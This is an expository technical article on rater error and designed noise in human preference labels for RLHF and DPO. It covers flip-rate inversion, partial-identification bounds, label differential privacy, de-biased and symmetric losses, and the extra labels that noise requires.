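# Known and unknown noise in human feedback: what can be guaranteed, and how rater error is estimated

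## What feedback noise is and how much can be known about it

Feedback noise is error in the human judgements that developers use to train and check AI systems. These judgements are usually preference labels, which raters give by reading two responses to the same question and marking the better one. Raters tire, misread the question or believe a confident wrong answer, so some of their labels differ from the ones they would endorse on a closer look. Error that someone adds on purpose is called designed noise. Under randomized response, for example, a random draw reverses some answers so that no recorded label reveals what its rater thought. The form and rate of designed noise are on record because someone chose them. There is no such record of the mistakes raters make on their own, and when there is also no justified probability model for them, as is often the case, they are called unmodelled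 rater error.

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and developers can avoid noise from human raters by training on the result. Helpfulness, safety and tone still depend on human judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat verifiable rewards, which come from such automatic checks, as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality.

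### From preference labels to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect preference labels on the pairs, and fit a reward model to the labels. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a question and a response. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those the raters compared.

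To get from labels to rewards, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Only differences in reward matter, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a question changes none of the probabilities.

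Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus penalty. The model that maximizes this objective gives each response its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the optimal model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so developers can fit the language model to the labels directly. DPO therefore makes the same assumption about raters as ordinary RLHF.

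Wrong labels strongly affect both DPO and standard reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO makes larger updates on pairs whose labels conflict with its current reward estimate, and the standard reward-model loss behaves the same way. If the estimate already puts the better response 2 units ahead, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a reversed label gets 0.88, about seven times as much.

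### Close choices, errors and the "true label"

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. If the responses are about equally good, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a split such as 55–45, and that split indicates that the gap in quality is small. A rater who presses the wrong key when one response is plainly better provides no such information about the gap.

Adding a constant error rate to the Bradley-Terry model changes its predictions most when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model alone, a response that is 5 units worse wins only 0.7% of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. When fitting the model, they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random,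 reasoning that people err at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this is equivalent to a flip rate (η, the probability that a label is reversed) of 5%. With this assumption, the response that is 5 units worse wins 5.6% of the time.

Later work also separates the two sources of disagreement. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, has one setting for how closely choices follow the reward and another for the probability of a mistaken flip. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines mislabelled data, in which every label flips with the same probability, and uncertain data, in which each label is drawn at random with a probability that depends on the reward gap. The two sources can be hard to tell apart in actual data. A 62–38 split on a single pair of responses is consistent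 with either a close choice or a clearer preference with some labels flipped.

Calling a label wrong also assumes that there is a "true label" to compare it with. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual procedure assumes each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the signal when raters disagree. They focus on the first two assumptions and draw on decades of survey research and psychology. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and some give an almost unrelated answer when asked again months later. People also construct preferences on the spot, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Two raters can answer different questions without noticing, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative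 and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question would not expose the problem.

It is reasonable to treat a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a measurable weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. They also accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. But they object that the same variability can come from a rater who has no preference or who reacts to the order of presentation, and that a random-choice model does not separate these cases. This objection seems sound. A calculation of the "true" share of labels recovers the answers raters would have given without one specified kind of error, but it does not show whether those answers express anything the raters value.

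### Four degrees of knowledge

Assuming a true answer exists, an analyst may know a lot or a little about the errors. In the best case, the analyst knows both the random rule that produces them and its rate, as when noise is added deliberately. For example, a privacy scheme that reverses 20% of labels has a flip rate of 20% regardless of who the raters are, although their own mistakes are a separate source of error.

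An analyst with less knowledge trusts the form of the noise but not any particular rate. Much work on rater error is in this position in practice, even when its theorems assume a known rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a known flip rate in their proofs but say that in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. Estimates of the rate can differ widely. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot responses, Im and Li cite work that finds more than 25% noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%, based on a program that flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples as having suspect labels. A flagged label is not always wrong, because an unpopular answer to a close choice can also look suspect.

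An analyst who also distrusts assumptions about the form of the noise may still assume that at most a fraction α of the labels is wrong, in any pattern. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies this assumption together with designed noise. In one of its settings, a random rule first privatizes each label, and then an adversary who can inspect the samples corrupts a fraction of them.

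In the extreme case where the analyst assumes nothing, the labels place no restriction on the true answers, because every label might be an error (Horowitz and Manski, 1992, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*).

### One set of labels under different assumptions

Suppose that 1,000 raters compare the same two responses and that 62% of the labels favour A. Let p be the share that would favour A without error and q the recorded share. If each label flips with probability η, regardless of the answer, the recorded votes for A consist of true votes that survived and opposing votes that flipped:

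q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the inversion formula:

p = (q − η) / (1 − 2η)

If 20% of labels are known to be flipped, an observed share of 62% corresponds to a true share of (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 70%. The correction also affects the reward model, because under Bradley-Terry a 70% share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, while the uncorrected 62% would give 0.49.

If the analyst knows only that the flip rate is between 10% and 30%, the same formula gives a true share between 65% and 80%. A has the majority throughout that range. The analyst could conclude this even knowing only that the flips are random and occur less than half the time, because such flips move any split towards 50–50 but cannot reverse it. If the flip rate is below 50%, the labels also limit it to at most 38%, because a higher rate would make the formula give a true share above 100%.

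Arbitrary errors lack this symmetry, since all of them may favour the same side. Suppose up to 20% of the 1,000 labels are arbitrary. If 200 are arbitrary and all are votes for A, then 420 of the 800 sound labels are votes for A, or 52.5%. If all 200 are votes for B, the figure is 620 of 800, or 77.5%. In general, if q is the observed share of votes for A and α is the maximum share of arbitrary labels, the share of sound labels that favour A lies between (q − α)/(1 − α) and q/(1 − α). This is Horowitz and Manski's result for what statisticians call contaminated sampling. With α at 30%, the range is about 46% to 89%, so the majority of sound labels could favour either A or B.

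Contaminated sampling requires errors to be independent of the true answer, so that the 800 sound labels can stand in for all 1,000. This condition fails if, for example, raters who really prefer B are more likely to make mistakes. Without the condition, the case is called corrupted sampling, and the range is q ± α. For α = 20%, the range is 42% to 82%, so the majority is in doubt. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, restates the two cases in terms of correct reports. Contaminated sampling at 20% requires that supporters of A and supporters of B each report correctly at least 80% of the time, while corrupted sampling requires only that 80% of all reports be correct.

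| Assumption about the errors | True share for A | Majority for A certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a rate of 20% | 70% | Yes |
| Random flips at a rate between 10% and 30% | 65% to 80% | Yes |
| Up to 20% arbitrary, independent of the true answer | 52.5% to 77.5% | Yes |
| Up to 30% arbitrary, independent of the true answer | about 46% to 89% | No |
| Up to 20% arbitrary, possibly dependent on the true answer | 42% to 82% | No |
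| Up to 30% arbitrary, possibly dependent on the true answer | 32% to 92% | No |
| None | 0% to 100% | No |

These ranges describe what an analyst can conclude after seeing the labels. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that robust statistics is usually used before any data arrive, to find the estimator that errors will disturb least. The two approaches can seem to contradict each other. An average is a textbook example of a fragile estimator, but *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows that the true average can be bounded under contaminated sampling.

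The table does not include sampling error. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the recorded share is about 1.5 percentage points. The corrected share of 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, because the correction divides by 0.60. A million labels would make both standard errors negligible but would not narrow the ranges for arbitrary errors.

### How the errors arise

The inversion formula assumes that noise affects all labels in the same way. Designed noise usually meets this assumption, because the random draw does not depend on the question, the other raters or the model in training. Rater error can violate it in several ways, and each changes how useful a given degree of knowledge about the noise is.

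The error may be item-dependent, meaning that its probability varies with the question or the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes this, and attributes the flips to outside causes such as distraction or malicious alteration of the labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a related pattern. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and they flip more often when the two are similar in strength. Under such noise, even a correct average flip rate can produce a wrong estimate. Suppose two systems, A and B, are compared on many questions. On half of the questions, 90% of raters prefer A and no labels flip. On the other half, raters split evenly and 40% of labels flip, which leaves the split even. The average flip rate is 20%, and the recorded share for A equals the true share, 70%. An analyst who applies the inversion formula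 with the correct average of 20% gets 83%. A better estimate would require knowing how the rate varies from item to item. A valid limit on the total amount of error does not require this information.

Raters also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability parameter, and note that a single number may be too crude, because the same person can be dependable on one type of question and not on another. Adding raters helps as long as they err independently. If each of three raters errs 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Shared error, a mistake that many raters make on the same items, removes this benefit. If all three accept the same fluent but false answers, the vote is wrong as often as any one of them, and their agreement makes the label look reliable. An analyst who infers an unknown flip rate from disagreement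 between raters will then underestimate it.

Finally, the error may change as training changes the model's responses. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high predicted reward, and some of these score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Liu and colleagues point out that the trained model may produce responses that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, so good accuracy on those comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Similarly, a measured flip rate, or a limit such as 20%, may be correct for the responses that raters saw at the start but too low for those the model produces later.

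## Guarantees when the noise is designed

Designed noise comes from survey research. In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) proposed a way to ask people about matters they might lie about, such as tax evasion. A spinner that only the respondent can see picks one of two opposite statements, "I have evaded tax" or "I have not evaded tax", and the respondent says whether it is true. This has the same effect as reversing a known share of honest answers. A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how often the spinner picks each statement and can use the inversion formula from the previous section to estimate the share of evaders in the sample.

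Preference labels can be sensitive too. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers, whose ratings of a model's recommendations may reveal their strategies and risk tolerance.

### Two forms of label privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what anyone else observes. Label differential privacy applies this limit to the labels alone and treats the questions and responses as public, since developers usually take the questions from existing collections.

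In local differential privacy, a random rule may change each label before the developer's training program receives it. The rule has privacy parameter ε if every possible output is at most e^ε times as probable under one true label as under the other, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Randomized response satisfies this definition if it flips each label with probability η = 1/(1 + e^ε). With 20% flips, a recorded vote for A is four times as probable from a rater who prefers A as from one who prefers B, so ε = ln 4, or about 1.39. An observer who thought both preferences equally likely beforehand can be at most 80% confident of the rater's preference after seeing the label. Training preserves the guarantee if it uses only the randomized labels, so the choice of loss function affects accuracy but not privacy.

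In the central form, the developer collects the true labels and protects only what it releases, such as a trained reward model. If any one label changes, the new probability of any set of outputs must be at most e^ε times the old one, plus a small allowance δ. Raters have to trust the developer with their answers, but the developer can add much less noise. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) analyses both forms for reward models.

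### The de-biased loss

Reward-model training and DPO both minimize a loss, which for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In the earlier example with 20% flips, a model that fits the labels as they stand learns the recorded share of 62% instead of the true 70%. The developer can correct this inside the loss. Write ℓ(y) for the loss on a recorded label y and ℓ(ȳ) for the loss on the reversed label. The de-biased loss is

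[(1 − η)·ℓ(y) − η·ℓ(ȳ)] / (1 − 2η)

Now let y be the true label. The record shows y with probability 1 − η and ȳ with probability η, so the de-biased loss is on average

{(1 − η)·[(1 − η)·ℓ(y) − η·ℓ(ȳ)] + η·[(1 − η)·ℓ(ȳ) − η·ℓ(y)]} / (1 − 2η)

= [(1 − η)² − η²]·ℓ(y) / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(y)

The terms in ℓ(ȳ) cancel, and (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η, so the average is the loss on the clean label. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* describes this correction as shifting and scaling the labels. If votes for A count as 1 and votes for B as 0, the correction replaces each recorded label z with (z − η)/(1 − 2η). At 20% flips, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. A true vote for A then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1.

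In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury and colleagues apply this loss to DPO and call the result robust DPO. The derivation above doesn't depend on the form of ℓ, so they can also de-bias reward-model training and two relatives of DPO that use other losses.

Label smoothing, which its users call conservative DPO when they apply it to DPO, looks similar but has a plus sign where the de-biased loss has a minus:

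(1 − η)·ℓ(y) + η·ℓ(ȳ)

Label smoothing is a biased correction because, on average, it has the same effect as flipping the labels again. In the same example, smoothing at 20% changes the model's target to 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38% = 57%. The corresponding reward gap is 0.29, which is further from the true 0.85 than the uncorrected 0.49. Smoothing can still help guard against overconfidence, its original purpose in classification.

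Under the Bradley-Terry model, ℓ(ȳ) equals ℓ(y) + h, where h is the predicted reward gap in favour of the response that the label marks as better. The de-biased loss therefore simplifies to ℓ(y) − h·η/(1 − 2η). Subtracting a term linear in h leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged, which makes the de-biased loss convenient for proofs. But it also lets a network that memorizes its training labels push the loss towards minus infinity by raising h without limit. The proofs rule this out by bounding the size of the rewards, and a developer needs some equivalent, such as stopping training early.

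### Bounds for reward models

In their paper on private reward estimation, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The features could be the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer, in which case training fits only the weights of the final layer. They measure error mainly by the typical mistake in the predicted reward gaps on the labelled pairs. With n labels flipped by randomized response, the de-biased loss gives an error of at most the order of

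(c/γ)·√(d/n)

with high probability, where c = 1/(1 − 2η) is the noise factor. In terms of privacy, c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

They also prove a lower bound on the expected squared error of any method that satisfies local label privacy, whatever random rule it uses. The error cannot be smaller than the order of d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n). The proof considers sets of candidate reward models that are hard to tell apart. A private rule makes the labels from these models more alike, so an analyst needs more labels to distinguish them. Since c equals 1 + 2/(e^ε − 1), the upper and lower bounds depend on n, d and ε in the same way, so no other random rule could improve on randomized response by more than a constant factor.

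However, the constant may be large. In the upper bound, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward gaps. If all gaps are close to zero, 1/γ is about 4, but if gaps can reach 5, it is about 150. 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest possible gap because a far better response wins nearly every comparison, so the labels contain little information about the exact size of the gap. The lower bound has no such factor, so the two bounds match only if the sizes of the features and weights are treated as fixed constants. Chowdhury and colleagues leave open whether a milder dependence on these sizes is possible.

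### The rate for robust DPO

A developer cares less about errors in the weights than about the reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best one. For robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues state in their abstract that this loss shrinks in proportion to c·√(d/n). *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* attributes a slower rate, n^(−1/4), to them. Halving the loss takes 4 times as many labels at the n^(−1/2) rate and 16 times as many at the n^(−1/4) rate.

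The general bound in *Provably Robust DPO* is the sum of a term proportional to c·√(d/n) and a term proportional to (d/n)^(1/4). Only the √(d/n) term remains if the sample covariance matrix of the features is invertible, which means that the labelled pairs differ in every direction of the feature space. Otherwise, the (d/n)^(1/4) term dominates for large n because it shrinks more slowly. The abstract assumes that the matrix is invertible.

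The slower term is an artifact of the proof. To handle directions in which the labelled pairs hardly differ, the proof adds a small constant λ to the covariance matrix, which contributes an error proportional to √λ. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof requires λ to be at least of order √(d/n), so √λ falls only as n^(−1/4). *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* requires only about d/n, so √λ falls as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the other term. Because both papers use the same estimator, robust DPO has the n^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when the sample covariance matrix is not invertible.

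This conclusion applies to log-linear policies, in which training adjusts the weights on fixed features. If training also changes the features, as it does when developers fine-tune a whole network, the error bound in *Provably Robust DPO* includes a term that doesn't go to zero as the number of labels grows.

### Ordinary likelihood with the flip rate built in

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and adjust the predicted probabilities. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a label probability P and labels are flipped with probability η, that label is recorded with probability η + (1 − 2η)·P. Training then maximizes the likelihood of the recorded labels under this formula. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in this way.

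Chowdhury and colleagues tried this method first in their paper on private reward estimation. They could prove an error bound only if ε exceeds the largest reward gap that the model allows. At 20% flips, the guarantee covers only gaps below 1.39, so no response could be expected to win more than 80% of comparisons. Allowing gaps of up to 3 would require a flip rate below 4.7%. The restriction arises because their proof requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and the built-in likelihood does not when flips are common. They designed the de-biased loss to avoid this restriction, and later papers adopted that loss.

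Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, show that the restriction came from the analysis and that the built-in likelihood is also near-optimal. They treat the recorded labels as ordinary data from a model that includes the flips. A standard result on maximum likelihood, which doesn't require a curved loss, then bounds the error in the predicted probabilities of the recorded labels. Flips shrink every difference between probabilities by the factor 1 − 2η, so an error in the recorded probabilities corresponds to an error c times as large in the clean ones. Converting probabilities to rewards adds a factor that, like 1/γ above, is exponential in the reward range. The resulting bound on the lost reward is proportional to c/√n and holds for general policy classes as well as log-linear ones.

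The same likelihood appeared slightly earlier in Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. They use it to fit a reward model and prove a matching lower bound for strong privacy, but they measure success by reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The lost value under that measure falls as c²/n instead of c/√n, because near the best policy a small error in the rewards reduces the value by only about the square of the error.

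The losses are easier to compare using the example from the previous section, in which the current estimate puts the better response 2 units ahead. Each weight in the table is the size of the update towards the recorded label when 20% of labels are flipped. The last column gives the reward gap that unlimited labels would produce when the true gap is 0.85.

| Loss | Weight on a correct label | Weight on a flipped label | Gap learned |
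|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| De-biased | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood with flips built in | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

The de-biased loss gives more weight to both flipped and correct labels than ordinary training does. Correct labels are four times as common, and the average update is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as with clean labels. The built-in likelihood treats a conflicting label as a probable flip and gives it little weight. Its average loss has its minimum in the right place but differs from the clean loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues count as a drawback.

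Weng and colleagues found no practical difference between three training losses in a small test. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,442 safety comparisons with ε = 0.5, a flip rate of about 38%, and had a larger language model judge its responses against the starting model's. The trained model won 61.5% of the time with the built-in likelihood, 62.0% with the de-biased loss and 61.6% with a squared loss on rescaled labels. Results varied by two to three percentage points between runs, so the test could not have detected a small advantage for any of the losses.

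### The price in data

The bounds for unpenalized reward are proportional to c/√n, so keeping the error constant requires c² = 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. Wu and colleagues express this as an effective sample size, and in their penalized setting too, n noisy labels are equivalent to about (1 − 2η)²·n clean ones.

| Flip rate η | Privacy parameter ε | Noise factor c | Flipped labels needed per clean label |
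|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 10 | 100 |

A project that would need 10,000 clean labels needs about 28,000 when 20% of labels are flipped, 250,000 at 40% and a million at 45%. The number needed rises steeply near 50%, where the recorded labels would contain no information.

These multiples compare bounds, and the multiple for a particular comparison may be higher. For estimating the share of raters who prefer A, the multiple at 20% flips is 2.8 if raters split evenly, 3.1 if 70% prefer A and 10.4 if 95% do. Clean labels are especially informative when raters nearly agree, so flips remove more information. The noise factor also grows with the number of responses. If raters pick the best of K responses and the random rule sometimes replaces their pick with one of the others, the factor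 is (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, this is 2.2 for two responses and 3.3 for four.

Central privacy adds much less error than local privacy. In Chowdhury and colleagues' central method, the developer trains on the true labels but adds a random linear term to the overall loss, with Gaussian coefficients whose size depends on ε and δ. This adds noise once for the whole dataset instead of once for each label. For small ε, and leaving aside the number of features, the extra error is of order 1/(ε√n) under local privacy and 1/(εn) under central privacy. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore divides the extra error by 10 under local privacy and by 100 under central privacy. However, the privacy proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Real training does not, so the developer would have to add further noise to the result.

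### When one rater gives many labels

The calculations so far consider each label separately, but raters often label hundreds of pairs, and their answers may all reflect the same opinion. Flipping each label independently doesn't hide an opinion that a rater expresses repeatedly. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, one label changes an observer's odds by a factor of at most 4, but ten labels from the same rater can change them by a factor of up to 4^10, or about a million.

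To protect all m of a rater's labels with a total privacy parameter of ε, randomized response must use ε/m for each label. For a total of ε = 1, the flip rate is 27% if the rater gives one label and 47.5% for each label if the rater gives ten, which raises the noise factor from 2.2 to 20.

Collecting more labels from each rater increases the error here, because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of the extra labels. Zhang and colleagues show that with n raters and m labels from each, the error of randomized response scales as √(m/n)/ε when m is large. The noise factor is then about 2m/ε, while the nm labels reduce the error only by a factor of √(nm). With 1,000 raters and ε = 1, going from one label per rater to ten roughly triples the error. A developer would do better to keep one label from each rater and discard the other nine, or to spread the work over more people.

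The difficulty comes from flipping labels one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for methods that protect each rater as a whole, and this bound falls as m grows. They approach it with a central method, in which the developer averages the gradients (the directions in which the labels push the model) over all of a rater's labels, removes outlying averages and adds noise to the result. An average over many labels varies less from rater to rater than a single label does, so hiding any one rater takes less noise. The method's upper bound still exceeds the privacy part of the lower bound by a factor of d, and raters must again trust the developer with their true answers.

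### Noise added to scores

Some raters give numerical scores instead of choosing between two responses. If a developer adds random noise with a mean of zero to each score, the noise does not bias averages, so they need no correction. It does increase the variance. If the original scores have variance σ² and the noise has variance τ², estimating an average with the same precision takes 1 + τ²/σ² times as many scores.

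Privacy may require large noise. Differential privacy commonly uses Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. For scores from 1 to 7 and ε = 1, the noise must mask a difference of up to 6 points, which requires a variance of 72. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the developer needs 33 times as many scores to estimate the mean with the same precision.

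The correction becomes harder if the developer turns noisy scores into preference labels. Suppose each score receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the response with the higher noisy score is labeled as preferred. The noise reverses the order of two responses 24% of the time if their original scores differ by 1 point, but only 1.7% of the time if they differ by 3. The flip rate is therefore item-dependent even though every score receives the same amount of noise, and a de-biased loss with a single flip rate would be wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by training on the noisy scores themselves. Randomizing the order in which raters see two responses also adds randomness by design, but it doesn't alter the recorded answers and is mainly useful for estimating rater error.

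### What the proofs assume besides the flip rate

Each flip must come from a fresh random draw, independent of the true label, the responses and the other flips. If a faulty program reused one draw for all the labels in each batch of 100, the de-biased loss would still be correct on average, but the labels in a batch would flip together, so the errors would average out much more slowly. The main theorem of Weng and colleagues for flipped labels does allow a developer to choose each new comparison based on previous labels, provided that the next flip is still a fresh draw and nobody tampers with the labels afterwards.

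The bounds on rewards and policies also assume a correct preference model. The de-biasing identity does not need this assumption, because it recovers the average loss on the original labels however raters produced them. It therefore also restores the raters' own mistakes. If raters reverse 10% of their answers by accident and a privacy scheme then flips 20%, the total flip rate is 26%, and de-biasing at 20% brings it back to 10%. To interpret the result as the reward that raters have in mind, the analyst must assume that their original answers follow the Bradley-Terry model or another known model, and that the class of rewards or policies includes the correct one. Weng and colleagues note that if the class lacks the correct policy, their bound gains a term for the distance to the closest one, and more labels do not reduce that term.

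Finally, the guarantees for the trained model require coverage, meaning that the labelled data represent the responses the model will produce. For example, if the two responses in every labelled pair have the same length, the labels contain no information about how much raters value brevity. The model could then learn to write at any length, and the data would not show whether this was an improvement. For linear rewards, coverage requires that the differences between paired responses together span every direction of the feature space that matters for the policy.

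For more general policies, Weng and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the target policy's probability of giving each response by the starting model's, then averaging this ratio over the target policy's responses. Suppose the target is the best policy, which gives a certain kind of answer 50% of the time, while the starting model gives it 1% of the time. If the relative frequencies within that kind, and among all other answers, are the same for both, the average ratio is 0.5 × (50/1) + 0.5 × (50/99), or about 25. Since the error bound grows with the square root of this ratio, the developer needs about 25 times as many labels to get the same bound as when the two policies coincide. If 20% of labels are flipped, this number is multiplied by about 2.8, for a total of about 70 times.

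Methods differ in which policies the data must cover. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* shows that pessimistic RLHF, which scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, needs coverage only of the policy it is compared with. Standard DPO does not account for uncertainty about rewards, and its guarantee requires coverage of every policy in the class. Weng and colleagues reduce this requirement for a variant of DPO by adding a second penalty, which discourages large increases in the probability of responses that were rare in the starting model.

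No algorithm can remove the need for coverage while the dataset is fixed, because Wu and colleagues' lower bound also contains a coverage factor. Collecting new labels on the model's own responses during training makes the guarantee depend less on the original data. Weng and colleagues prove a bound for this online setting with the same noise factor, but its coverage term depends on the set of possible policies instead of the dataset. Wu and colleagues prove a related result but tested only their offline algorithm, because the online one would take too much computation.

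## Guarantees when the form of the noise is known but not its rate

The corrections for designed noise all use the flip rate, which is not on record for ordinary raters. If every label still flips at random with the same probability, the earlier relation between the true share p and the recorded share q holds, and subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2)

Flips therefore multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2η. This factor is positive for any flip rate below one half, so the majority answer stays the same but its margin shrinks. If 70% of raters prefer A, the recorded share is 66% at a flip rate of 10%, 58% at 30% and 52% at 45%.

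A smaller margin takes more votes to detect. When 70% of raters prefer A, about 15 votes without flips are enough for A to win a majority 95% of the time, but with a 45% flip rate it takes about 1,700. The analyst also cannot tell from the labels alone whether the flip rate is below one half. A true share of 70% with 20% flips and a true share of 30% with 80% flips both produce a recorded share of 62%, so the analyst needs some other reason to believe that raters are right more often than wrong.

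Automatic checkers have a similar property. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, correct answers earn 1 − a − b more reward on average than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same question. In that analysis, learning moves towards correct answers if 1 − a − b is positive and away from them if it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down. But in one of those studies, training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although 1 − a − b was still 0.4.

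### Symmetric losses

A developer can build the same property into training by choosing a symmetric loss, for which the loss on a label and the loss on the reversed label always add up to the same constant K. Let z be the predicted reward gap in favour of the response that the rater really prefers. With flips, the average loss is

(1 − η)·ℓ(z) + η·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2η)·ℓ(z) + ηK

Flips only rescale the clean loss and add a constant. The reward model with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on labels with flips, and the developer does not need to know η to find it. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is an example, with K = 1.

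The ordinary logistic loss is not symmetric. Flips add η·z to its average, which penalizes large correct gaps and can reverse which of two reward models has the lower loss. Suppose model 1 ranks 90% of pairs correctly, always with a gap of 3, and model 2 ranks 80% correctly, always with a gap of 0.6. On clean labels, model 1 has the lower logistic loss, 0.35 against 0.56. With 30% flips, model 2 has the lower loss, 0.67 against 1.07. The sigmoid loss is lower for model 1 with or without the flips. Training with the logistic loss can often avoid the reversal by shrinking model 1's gaps, but not always, because the same weights determine the rewards on many pairs.

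In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use symmetric losses in both RLHF and DPO. If most raters prefer the response with the higher true reward, the data cover every pair of responses, and labels are unlimited, the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. They also prove that maximizing any reward that ranks responses correctly, minus the usual penalty, produces a model with a higher average true reward than the starting model, though not necessarily the best possible one. The average rises because the resulting model moves probability from lower-ranked to higher-ranked responses.

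Symmetric losses do not recover the size of reward gaps. If nothing limits the rewards, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the gap is infinite, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the better response. In DPO, an infinite gap means the worse response has zero probability, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. In practice, the gaps depend on when training stops and on what the network can represent.

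Nishimori and colleagues also let the flip rate depend on whether the better response comes first or second. They argue that such noise is equivalent to a single average rate, because swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. However, this equivalence requires the responses to be in random order when raters see them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and 40% of votes for the first response flip but no votes for the second do. If A always comes first, its recorded share is 36%, and swapping the responses afterwards does not restore the flipped votes. If A comes first half of the time, its share is 36% when it is first and 76% when it is second, which averages to 56%, so A keeps its majority.

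Showing the responses in random order does not help if the rater's bias depends on which model wrote them. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a rater who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. If this rater always chooses GPT-4, the label is wrong whenever the older model's response is better. The flip rate for those pairs is then 1, which violates the theorem's assumption that flip rates are below one half.

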